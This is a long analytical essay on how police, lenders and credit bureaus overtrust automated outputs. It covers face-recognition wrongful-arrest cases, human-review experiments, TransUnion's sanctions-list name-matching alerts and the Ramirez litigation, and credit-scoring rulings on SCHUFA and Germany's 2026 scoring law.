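In August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his driver's licence looked fake and refused. The face-recognition search used a clear image of his face from a camera recording.

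Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports what Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges happened next. Detective Ryan Kilmer's search returned two images, an old police photograph of Osorio and a picture from a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded, for unclear reasons, that the profile was also Osorio's. In the sworn complaint he used to get an arrest warrant, he did not mention face recognition, and wrote instead that he had found the police photograph with investigative tools, compared it with the video and found that the two men matched.

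According to Osorio, the pictures show little resemblance except that both men are Black and have facial hair. Their head shapes, features, haircuts and complexions differ. Osorio lived in Nebraska and was at work there when the man presented the cheque. Police in Florida arrested him in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody before being released on bail. Prosecutors dropped the case in May. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

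### Line-ups that repeat the search

Dillon's arrest seems to have rested on the search result and the employee's choice from the line-up, but that choice largely depended on the search result. The software had searched a huge collection of photographs for faces like the suspect's. Police then showed the employee one of those faces beside several others that had not come from such a search. A witness who remembered the suspect reasonably well would tend to pick the person who looked most like him, whether or not that person was guilty.

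How police found a suspect affects how strongly a line-up identification points to guilt, as some invented figures show. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 70% of the time when he is in the line-up. Suppose the witness picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found him some other way, such as through a tip about his car, but 50% of the time if he is a close look-alike found by software. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 7 in the first case, but by only 1.4 in the second. For a candidate with a 4% chance of being the culprit, as in the earlier example, this raises the chance to about 23% in the first case and about 6% in the second.

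The witness's identification is not independent of the face-recognition search, because the search determined whose photograph she saw. This is true even if she is honest and careful and has never heard of the search. An officer who counts both multipliers in full makes the same mistake as the doctor who took a sepsis alert as independent confirmation after her own orders had triggered it.

The same problem affects an officer's own comparison of the two photographs. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error* (2026) describes how Maryland police accused Kimberlee Williams of bank fraud in 2021. The detective wrote that he had confirmed the identification by comparing her photo with one of the suspect. The ACLU calls this check worthless because the software had already selected her for looking similar. The check is nearly worthless when the officer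 sees a resemblance, but a clear difference is strong evidence that the software was wrong. Osorio alleges that Kilmer ignored such a difference.

### Experiments on people who check the software

People are bad at matching strangers' faces even without advice from software. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) cites a study in which people compared a probe image with eight candidates chosen by an algorithm and were right less than 70% of the time. Professional examiners have also made errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches.

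Howard and colleagues tested whether a label changes what people see. They gave 376 volunteers pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group judged the faces without help. The others saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from either a computer or a human. Each pair carried the "same" label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

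| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels had about the same effect whether volunteers thought a computer or a person had produced them, although more volunteers distrusted people's ability to identify a face than a computer's. Howard and colleagues also calculated how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, separately from how readily they answered "same" overall. The labels changed how readily volunteers answered "same" but did not measurably affect their ability to tell the pairs apart. Volunteers could apparently see the differences between the faces just as well, but a "same" label made them accept a weaker resemblance as a match.

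*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments on whether people can correct a simulated system that is more than 90% accurate. Seeing the system's decisions improved people's performance, but they still did worse than the system would have done alone. Like the radiologists reading mammograms, they followed the software too much in some cases and too little in others. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that most people judge correctly without help.

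Both of these studies used pairs of faces, but police usually see a list of candidates. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a robber and pictures of three candidates. They told participants that software had scored the candidates 98, 90 and 84 for similarity, but had assigned the scores at random. All three candidates were presumably innocent.

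The scores affected how similar the faces seemed. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the candidate with a score of 98 an average rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for a score of 90 and 3.20 for 84. But the scores did not affect whom people chose as the robber. Of the 110 participants who chose someone, 38 picked the candidate with the highest score, 35 the middle one and 37 the lowest. Perhaps the scores raised or lowered people's ratings without much changing how they saw the face.

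In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with randomly assigned biographical details, which did affect the choice. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, and 23% chose the one who had supposedly served in the military. The two tasks used different faces, all white in the first and all Black in the second, so it isn't certain that a criminal record influences people more than a score does. Everyone in a police database of arrest photos has some kind of record.

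This experiment doesn't show that confidence scores are harmless, because the participants had no training and mostly failed an attention check, and the candidates didn't look much like the robber. An officer who reads "93% match" in a report may also never see the other candidates. The order of candidates can matter too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled the lists from a fingerprint database. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

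The most worrying result may be how many participants chose someone when they could have answered "none of them". About 74% in the first task and 57% in the second accused an innocent person. In a proper police line-up, most of the faces belong to people known to be innocent, so police can usually recognise a wrong guess. They cannot do this with a candidate list, because every face on it is a possible suspect.

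### What the courts have decided

On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Osorio's lawsuit to go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge found good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had explained how he identified Osorio.

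Kilmer had claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had held that relying on face recognition alone was unconstitutional. Meredith answered that courts had already ruled against relying on unreliable evidence and against getting people arrested through recklessly false statements, and that any reasonable officer would have known better even without those rulings. The Florence police's own policy included a warning that Kilmer needed to investigate further.

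Meredith compared unquestioning trust in face recognition to trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, but accepted that the software is probably more reliable. It is much more reliable, since the search in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 900,000 and a random answer would have left them unchanged. But the comparison fits what Kilmer allegedly did, which was to trust the result without trying to find out whether Osorio was one of the false candidates. The ruling is preliminary, so Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and Kilmer may still win immunity if the evidence shows otherwise.

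Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 10 hours. A face-recognition search of gas station video had led police to put her photo in a line-up, and the victim picked her. In August 2025, federal judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit, according to the Associated Press article *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Levy ruled that Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, since the officer wasn't immediately aware of any evidence ruling Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

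The two decisions don't directly conflict, because no witness had picked Osorio. Together they suggest that an officer who adds a line-up to a search result may be safer in court than one who doesn't, even if the line-up adds very little evidence. Dillon's suit may test this, since it also involves a line-up. Detroit police have changed their rules and no longer make arrests based on line-ups that came from a face-recognition search.

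The Ohio case concerns a search warrant and a man who may well be guilty. In February 2024, someone shot a man on a Cleveland street, who later died at home. Street cameras recorded the shooting, but not clearly enough to identify the gunman. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man whose clothes, build and walk were similar to the gunman's leave the area of a nearby apartment building and go to a shop. They sent pictures from the shop's cameras to the Fusion Center. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) reports that Clearview returned eight photos, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, who was on parole.

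In his application for a warrant to search Tolbert's apartment, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" through the Fusion Center. He did not mention face recognition, the other people in the results or the disclaimer. Officers found a gun and a black Adidas tracksuit like the one the gunman appeared to be wearing. In January 2025 the trial judge excluded everything found in the search, comparing the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant whose information was "admittedly unreliable".

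An appeals court reversed that order in September 2025 but did not approve the warrant. According to *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), the trial judge should have decided whether the detective knowingly or recklessly made false or misleading statements, and whether the application would still show probable cause without them. He should also have decided whether the detective had presented an important inference of his own as a fact. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge for those findings.

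The state later appealed again, and in an April 2026 brief the ACLU asked the appeals court to keep the evidence out. Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) described the appeal as still pending in June.

Tolbert's case is harder than Dillon's because police had evidence that didn't come from the software. The search gave them a name for the man in the shop, but detectives had already linked him to the gunman by his clothes, build and walk, and had seen him enter the apartment. A judge could reasonably find this enough for a warrant. The defence counters that cameras showed the gunman entering and leaving a different building on the night of the shooting. Either way, the judge couldn't weigh the "identification" properly without knowing that it was a search result.

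### Who is at fault, and what the searches are worth

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, denies responsibility for Dillon's arrest. In its reply to the lawsuit, quoted in Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office says that results are "never 'matches'" and that any officer who treated one as probable cause is solely liable. The office also says that its agreement with the Jacksonville Beach police required officers to be trained before using the system.

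This reply has considerable merit. The software returned a list of possible matches, and people turned one of them into a near-certain identification. O'Connell did not ask the restaurant for its payment records, and better software would not have changed that. But the defence is weaker if users keep making the same mistake. Officers can easily mistake a figure such as 93% for a probability when they receive it without the rest of the list or an explanation of the scale, and someone decides whether to present results that way.

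Supporters of facial recognition say it gives police somewhere to start. In News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, an Ohio police chief named Swanson says a result is "not evidence" and is "just to give us direction". In one case the article describes, police compared the search results with a driver's licence photo. They arrested the man two weeks later, after he returned to the same store, reportedly in the same clothes, which gave them evidence beyond the search results.

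This use is very helpful because it reduces ten million people to about ten, and a detective can then check where each of the ten was at the time. The best algorithms now match faces about as accurately as trained examiners. The usual alternative is to publish the picture and ask the public for names, which can also turn up innocent look-alikes.

The fifteen known wrongful arrests are also few compared with the number of searches police run. Untrained users at just seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches, according to a government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka. But nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures, because not every search leads to an arrest and many wrongful arrests may never become public. Dillon, Lipps and Osorio could each show that they had been somewhere else, but an innocent person who had been home alone would have found it much harder to get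 the charges dropped.

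## Credit reports that flagged customers as possible terrorists

Name-matching software, like face-matching software, can flag innocent people. In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, began selling lenders an add-on to its credit reports. The add-on checked each customer's name against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It flagged thousands of people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. In 2011 a car salesman told one of them, Sergio Ramirez, that he was on a "terrorist list". Ramirez's lawsuit reached the US Supreme Court.

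### How the name check worked

The list belongs to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. American businesses generally may not deal with anyone on the list, and deliberate violations of some sanctions laws carry fines of up to $10 million and long prison terms.

When a car dealer or bank requested a credit report, TransUnion passed the customer's name to another company, Accuity, whose software searched the list. At first the software counted similar names as matches, such as "Cortez" and "Cortes". If it found a match, TransUnion printed an alert on the first page of the report, with details of the listed person.

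The software compared only first and last names. It ignored middle names, birth dates, addresses, Social Security numbers and citizenship, although lenders often supplied several of these. According to Plaintiff Magazine, the dealership had submitted Ramirez's full name, birth date, Social Security number and address. TransUnion was more careful with tax liens and bankruptcies, adding them to a person's report only if at least one detail besides the name matched, according to the Ninth Circuit's appeals ruling in his case, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020).

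TransUnion explained that a name was the only item that every entry on the list contained. That is a reason not to require a matching birth date for every alert, but it doesn't justify ignoring birth dates that were available. In the two cases that reached the appeals courts, the credit report itself contained enough information to rule out the match:

| Customer | Born | Person on the list | Born |
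|---|---|---|---|
| Sandra Jean Cortez | May 1944 | Sandra Cortes Quintero | June 1971 |
| Sergio L. Ramirez | 1976 | Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre | November 1951 |
| Sergio L. Ramirez | 1976 | Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera | January, in the 1960s |

### Why nearly every alert was false

There can't be more correct alerts than there are listed people who apply for credit in the United States, and there are probably very few of them. The number of false alerts grows with the number of customers.

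Suppose the list includes a man called Jose Garcia, and 5,000 other adults in the United States share his first and last name. If he also lives there and each of them applies for one loan, TransUnion sends out 5,001 alerts and one is correct, a positive predictive value of 0.02%. But a man under American sanctions may well live abroad. If the chance that he is in the country is 1%, about one alert in 500,000 is correct.

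Comparing birth dates as well removes more than 99.99% of the false alerts. Adults born over a span of 60 years have about 22,000 possible birth dates, so on average only 0.23 of the other 5,000 share his. If he is certainly in the country, about 81% of the remaining alerts are right. If there is only a 1% chance that he is, about 4% are right, so a lender would still have to check a passport or some other document before refusing anyone.

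In late 2010, TransUnion began requiring names to match exactly, which the Ninth Circuit reports cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. If those figures are shares of all customers checked, a million credit checks would produce 5,000 false alerts instead of 50,000. A specificity of 99.5% would be excellent for a depression questionnaire, but even if ten of the million customers were on the list, only about one alert in 500 would be correct. Exact matching will also miss a listed person whose name the lender spells differently.

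TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its alerts had ever been correct. Some may have been, but the company had sold the product for years without evidence that it had identified anyone on the list.

### Sandra Cortez and the first lawsuit

The Third Circuit's *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010) describes Sandra Cortez's attempt to buy a car in Colorado in March 2005. Cortez, who was born in Chicago, had checked her credit report beforehand, and it showed a very good score of about 760. The copy TransUnion sent to the dealership also contained eight entries about Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian, each under a heading that said the names matched.

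The finance manager had never seen an alert like this. He called his regional director, looked up the list on the Treasury's website and planned to compare birth dates if he found the name. He also asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad and told her he would have to check with the FBI. Cortez later wrote that she had spent six and a half hours at the dealership. That evening the staff decided she "probably" wasn't the person on the list and sold her the car.

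The manager was right to check, and the check eventually worked. It took hours, even though the report already listed both birth dates, which were 27 years apart.

Cortez then tried to have the alert removed. TransUnion's staff told her by phone that it wasn't on her report, which was true only of the version that customers receive. She disputed it three more times in writing. TransUnion replied that the information did not currently appear on her report, but when the dealership requested a new copy in June, the alert was still there. A TransUnion manager testified that the company's policy was never to reinvestigate these alerts.

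A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. In August 2010 the Third Circuit upheld the verdict. TransUnion had argued that "match" meant only "possible match". The court answered that the jury could read the word in context. The dealership had asked about one particular customer, and TransUnion's reply gave the impression that she was the person on the list.

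### Sergio Ramirez at the dealership

On February 27, 2011, six months after that ruling, Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. The couple chose a car and agreed on a price, and the dealership ran credit checks on both of them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), his report carried the alert "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE". The salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list".

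The claim grew stronger at each step. TransUnion announced the product in 2002 in a notice included in the trial record filed with the U.S. Supreme Court. It said an alert identified a name as "possibly being involved" with people under sanctions. The alert itself left out "possibly". This was still literally true, because Ramirez's first and last names did match names on the list. But the salesman took a statement about two names to be a statement about Ramirez himself. He also treated a sanctions list that includes drug traffickers as a list of terrorists.

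TransUnion had supposedly changed "match" to "potential match" in November 2010, but the report that reached the dealership three months later still used the word "matches". Ramirez saw the milder wording only in a letter that TransUnion later sent him.

The salesman refused to check whether Ramirez was the person on the list, although, like the students in the flight simulator, he had the correct information in front of him. About an hour later he sold the car to Ramirez's wife, on her credit alone. His willingness to sell the car to the same household suggests that he was more worried about breaking a rule than convinced that Ramirez was dangerous.

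Ramirez called the Treasury, which referred him to TransUnion, where staff repeatedly told him there was no alert. The company then sent him a copy of his credit report without the alert. The separate letter arrived a day later. It called him a "potential match" but didn't explain how to dispute it. He cancelled a family holiday in Mexico. TransUnion removed the alert after he consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company.

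### What lenders had agreed to do

TransUnion's contracts did not allow lenders to treat an alert as a finding. The standard clause barred them from taking "any adverse action against any consumer based solely on" the service. A 2010 agreement in the trial record required a company that resold the alerts to get the same promise in writing from each buyer. The Treasury's website also described an alert as a reminder to compare the customer's details with those on the list, and advised lenders to ignore the alert if the details differed.

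The salesman did what the clause prohibited. The clause resembles Bamboo Health's warning about NarxCare scores, but it is easier to apply because a lender can usually confirm or rule out a match by comparing two birth dates. However, nothing ensured that the person reading the alert knew about the clause. In Cortez's case, the report sent to the dealership didn't explain what an alert meant or whom to contact about it.

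The same clause made lenders "solely responsible" for any action that federal law required after a match. A salesman might expose the business to heavy penalties by wrongly accepting a customer, but would lose only one sale by wrongly turning one away. Like doctors worried about their licences, he could have reason to refuse a customer even if he doubted the alert.

Ramirez's trial lawyers told Plaintiff Magazine that TransUnion charged merchants an extra fee each time it reported a match. If so, false alerts brought in money, which gave the company a reason not to filter alerts more strictly.

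The Treasury had also told credit bureaus to say in their alerts that a customer's information was similar to an entry on the list, and not to say that it matched unless they had verified the match. In October 2010, Treasury officials wrote to TransUnion that a product without "rudimentary checks" could "create more confusion than clarity" and harm innocent people.

### The verdict and the divided class

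Ramirez sued in 2012 on behalf of the 8,185 people who had requested their credit file in the first seven months of 2011 and received a letter like his. In 2017 a jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act by failing to follow reasonable procedures to make the alerts accurate, leaving the alerts out of the files that customers requested, and sending the separate letters without the required summary of customers' rights. The jury awarded each person $984.22 in damages under the Act and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, which brought the total to about $40 million.

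The Supreme Court took up the narrower question of who could sue. The Constitution lets federal courts hear a claim only from someone with a real stake in it, a requirement known as *standing*. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to possible lenders during those seven months. The other 6,332 had alerts in their files, but TransUnion had not sent their reports to any lender in that period.

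In June 2021 the Court ruled by five votes to four that only the 1,853 had standing to seek damages for the inaccurate alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a person suing over a broken law must have suffered a concrete harm, similar to one that courts have traditionally recognised. For the 1,853, that harm was damage to their reputation, as in defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was misleading but not false. Kavanaugh replied that the harm from being called a "potential terrorist" is close enough to the harm from being called a terrorist. Ramirez's experience supports this, since the word "potential" did little to protect him from a reader who ignored it.

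Kavanaugh compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might send the alerts later could justify a court order to stop it, but not damages for harm that hadn't happened. He compared these class members to a woman who gets home safely despite a reckless driver behind her. There was also no evidence that they knew about the alerts in their files. For the two claims about the mailings, the majority found that only Ramirez had standing, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that other class members even opened them.

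Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent, joined by the Court's three liberal justices. He argued that Congress had given each customer a personal right to accurate reporting, and that courts had for centuries heard claims over such rights without requiring proof of further damage. He also thought the risk was high enough to meet the majority's test, because TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the reports in only seven months. Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate dissent, asked why it was "so speculative" that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

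The dissenters have the stronger argument about risk. The class sought damages for a 46-month period. If 22.6% of people had their reports sent out in every seven months, independently each time, about 81% would have had a report sent out at least once. That estimate is probably too high, because people often request their file when they are about to borrow, and the same people may apply repeatedly. But the true share was very likely well above 22.6%. Kavanaugh called a similar argument "serious" but rejected it because the class had to prove at trial which reports TransUnion had sent.

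Only Ramirez testified about what a lender did with his alert, so nobody knows how many of the others among the 1,853 lost a loan, waited for hours like Cortez or never noticed a problem.

The decision overturned the $40 million judgment and returned the case to the Ninth Circuit, which could reconsider whether Ramirez should represent the class. At the reduced rate, awards to the 1,853 alone would total about $9.1 million.

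### What changed in the product and the rules

TransUnion made few changes after losing to Cortez. Besides requiring exact names and changing the wording, it began showing the alerts on the reports it sent to customers in July 2011, so that they could see what lenders saw. It had also asked Accuity to improve the software further, but those improvements did not arrive until 2013.

In November 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of credit bureaus, stated in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* that a bureau is not using reasonable procedures if it matches records to people by first and last name alone, even when the names are identical. By that standard, TransUnion's switch to exact name matching would not have been enough.

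The agency withdrew this opinion on May 12, 2025. It was one of 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. In its notice, the CFPB (2025) said it would issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. That reason applied to all 67 documents and doesn't imply that matching by name alone is accurate.

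The withdrawal did not overturn the Cortez decision or change the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which still requires reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". So in 2026 a credit bureau that matches by name alone can still lose a lawsuit like Cortez's. But a customer who wants damages in federal court has to show that the bureau sent the alert to someone else, or prove some other concrete harm. Thomas noted that state courts, which don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, may hear the other claims.

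## Credit scores that decide loan applications

Lenders usually combine a credit report with a credit score, which rates the risk that a borrower won't repay. A lender can sensibly refuse everyone below a certain score even if nearly all of them would have repaid, so a refusal doesn't show that the applicant would have defaulted. In Germany, one company's score influences lenders so strongly that the EU's highest court treated calculating it as a decision about the customer.

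### How a scorecard turns odds into points

Many lenders use a *scorecard*, which awards points for facts about an applicant, such as the age of their oldest bank account or whether they have missed payments. To build one, a developer sorts old loans into "good" and "bad", where "bad" often means that the borrower fell at least 90 days behind. A statistical model, usually logistic regression, then estimates how much each fact changes the odds of repayment. The scorecard converts those odds to points:

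Score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

The odds are the number of people who repay for each person who doesn't, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, any fact that doubles the odds adds the same number of points, whatever the applicant's score was before.

The developer chooses the scale. Suppose 600 points means odds of 30 to 1, and every 20 points doubles the odds. The factor is then 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.9, and the offset is 600 − 28.9 × ln 30, or about 502. A score of 580 is 20 points below 600, so it means odds of 15 to 1.

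| Score | Odds of repaying | Would repay, out of 100 | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 97 | 3 |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 94 | 6 |
| 560 | 7.5 to 1 | 88 | 12 |
| 540 | 3.75 to 1 | 79 | 21 |
| 502 | 1 to 1 | 50 | 50 |

A lender that refuses every applicant who scores 580 refuses about 94 people who would repay for every 6 who would default. On this scale, only applicants who score below 502 are more likely to default than to repay.

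These figures assume that the scorecard is well calibrated, but in a recession the odds may fall at every score.

### Why lenders refuse people who would probably repay

Suppose a lender earns €300 on each repaid loan and loses €6,000 on each default. If it lends to 160 people who score 580, 150 repay, earning it €45,000, and 10 default, costing it €60,000. The lender loses €15,000 overall. It breaks even when 20 customers repay for every one who defaults, which corresponds to a score of about 588, so refusing everyone below 588 is a sound policy.

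The cut-off depends on the lender's costs as well as the applicant's risk, so one lender may be right to accept an applicant whom another should reject. If the lender can recover half its loss on a car loan by selling the car, each default costs it €3,000. It then breaks even at odds of 10 to 1, or about 568 points, and should accept the applicant with 580.

When a lender refuses an applicant, it also can't find out whether that person would have repaid, much as a court that sets cash bail can't find out how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. The lender's records show which accepted borrowers defaulted, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. To estimate how many would have, a lender can accept a few people below the cut-off or check how refused applicants repay other lenders.

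The score may also leave out important facts. A petitioner to the German parliament argued that credit agencies know nothing about people's income or wealth and should lower a score only for specific negative entries (Bundestag, 2026). Parliament closed the petition in June 2026 without granting the request. The proposed rule would stop agencies from distinguishing between people who have never missed a payment, even if one of them had just taken out five loans. But the petitioner's point about income is a good reason for a lender to look beyond the score.

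### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private company with data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Banks, shops and phone companies buy its scores. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) describes how a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

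OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered that information a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In 2020 the data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ took the authority to court in Wiesbaden.

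The case depended on whether SCHUFA's scoring fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If SCHUFA merely supplied information, its scoring would not be a "decision" and Article 22 would not apply to it.

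In December 2023 the CJEU rejected that argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score is too low.

The judges were also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain her score, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank would have to explain its refusal, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

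The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling is a strong argument against the defence that only the user of a score is responsible, which Bamboo Health and the Pinellas County sheriff also used for their tools. But the ruling doesn't show that German banks misread SCHUFA's scores. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below its cut-off may be making a sound business decision. The court was deciding who must answer to the applicant and did not assess the score's accuracy.

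This kind of scoring was therefore prohibited unless an exception applied. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

### Proving that the score decided

Under the ruling, a score's legal status depends on how the company receiving it uses it. The same score can count as a decision if a bank follows it strictly, but only as information if a shop treats it as one factor among several. Customers usually can't tell how their score was used.

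German courts disagreed about when a credit score counts as an automated decision. In April 2025, a court in Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them heavily, unless someone proves otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Two months later, an appeals court in Nuremberg ruled that a mere possibility of influence is not enough (Gesetze Bayern, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025).

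Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a compromise on October 21, 2026, in four cases about SCHUFA. According to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, customers still have to prove that the score strongly influenced the decision, but this is now easier. If they show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, the court presumes that the decision depended heavily on the score. SCHUFA can try to rebut that presumption.

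Timing alone is fairly weak evidence, since a bank may have refused someone for low income. However, SCHUFA can ask the bank why, which is much harder for the customer. None of the four claimants has won yet. The Federal Court sent their cases back because the Dresden appeals court had partly ruled in their favour without establishing how the scores affected particular contracts.

### The €10 phone contract

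A second European case concerned what a scoring company has to explain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information the agency gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Viennese court handling the case saw clear signs that this information didn't match the assessment behind the refusal.

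An expert appointed by that court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check for consistency. The CJEU chose a simpler standard in February 2025, holding that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula doesn't satisfy this, because most people wouldn't understand it.

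The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much different data would have changed the result. Using the scorecard above and a cut-off of 588, a company might say, "You scored 580. If your oldest bank account were five years older, you would have scored 595." That would help an applicant spot a wrong entry or decide when to apply again, but they wouldn't learn from it that 94 of 100 people with their score would repay.

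Trade secrets no longer justify a blanket refusal to explain. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one used to turn CK down.

### Germany's new scoring law

Germany first tried to create a legal exception for scoring in 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament passed it. Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026) reports that parliament approved a new version on April 17, 2026, and it took effect on November 20. The law permits automated scoring under certain conditions. The Bundestag's committee report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), contains the law's text and the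 reasons for it.

Scoring companies are not allowed to use a person's age, sex, name, address data, social media data, bank transactions or sensitive data such as health records. They are also not allowed to process the scores for other purposes. Anyone who asks can learn which data went into their score, which criteria mattered most, how informative the score is and who received it. Customers can also contest a decision based on a score and ask for a human to decide.

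The duty to say how informative a score is comes closest to preventing people from concluding more from the score than it can support. The Bundestag committee suggests reporting a Gini coefficient, which in credit scoring usually means twice the area under the ROC curve, minus 1. A coin toss would get 0, and a scorecard with an area of 0.75 would get 0.5. But this figure measures how well the scorecard ranks everyone, not how well calibrated it is, and the law requires information about the individual score. The share of people with the same score who repaid would be much easier to understand. The committee also recommends comparing a person's score with those of other parts of the population, which helps somewhat.

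The right to a human decision may be less valuable than it sounds. For its cost estimate, the committee assumed about 20,000 challenges a year, and 15 minutes of work on each to gather data and write a reply. That might be enough to find an incorrect entry, but probably not to reassess someone's finances. (The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight.)

Bitkom (2026), which represents the digital industry, objected that a complete ban on address and account data would hamper fraud prevention. The committee replied in its reasons that the ban applies only to calculating scores, so online shops can still check addresses for fraud. The AfD, a party that voted against the law, argued that borrowers would consent to the use of banned data to get better terms. This could happen because the GDPR's exception for consent still applies.

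The scope of the bans is also unclear. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* points out that the law doesn't specify whether "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address. The age of a person's oldest bank account raises a similar question, since someone who has had an account for 30 years must be at least 30.

### SCHUFA's new score and the lenders that don't use it

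The German credit bureau SCHUFA changed its score in March 2026. According to *Neuer Schufa-Score*, the old score used 250 criteria, which the company kept secret. The new score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points SCHUFA awards for twelve criteria. Expatica reports that having no payment defaults is worth up to 264 points, and that time at the current address also counts.

Some people's scores fell when SCHUFA switched to its new score, although they had seen no change in their finances or behaviour. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) found such complaints among cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May. Its report can't show how common such falls were, because people whose scores rose had little reason to seek advice. The falls do show that a low score partly reflects the agency's choice of model, which a lender overlooks if it treats the score as a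 personal trait. They don't prove that the new score is worse, since the old one may have been too high.

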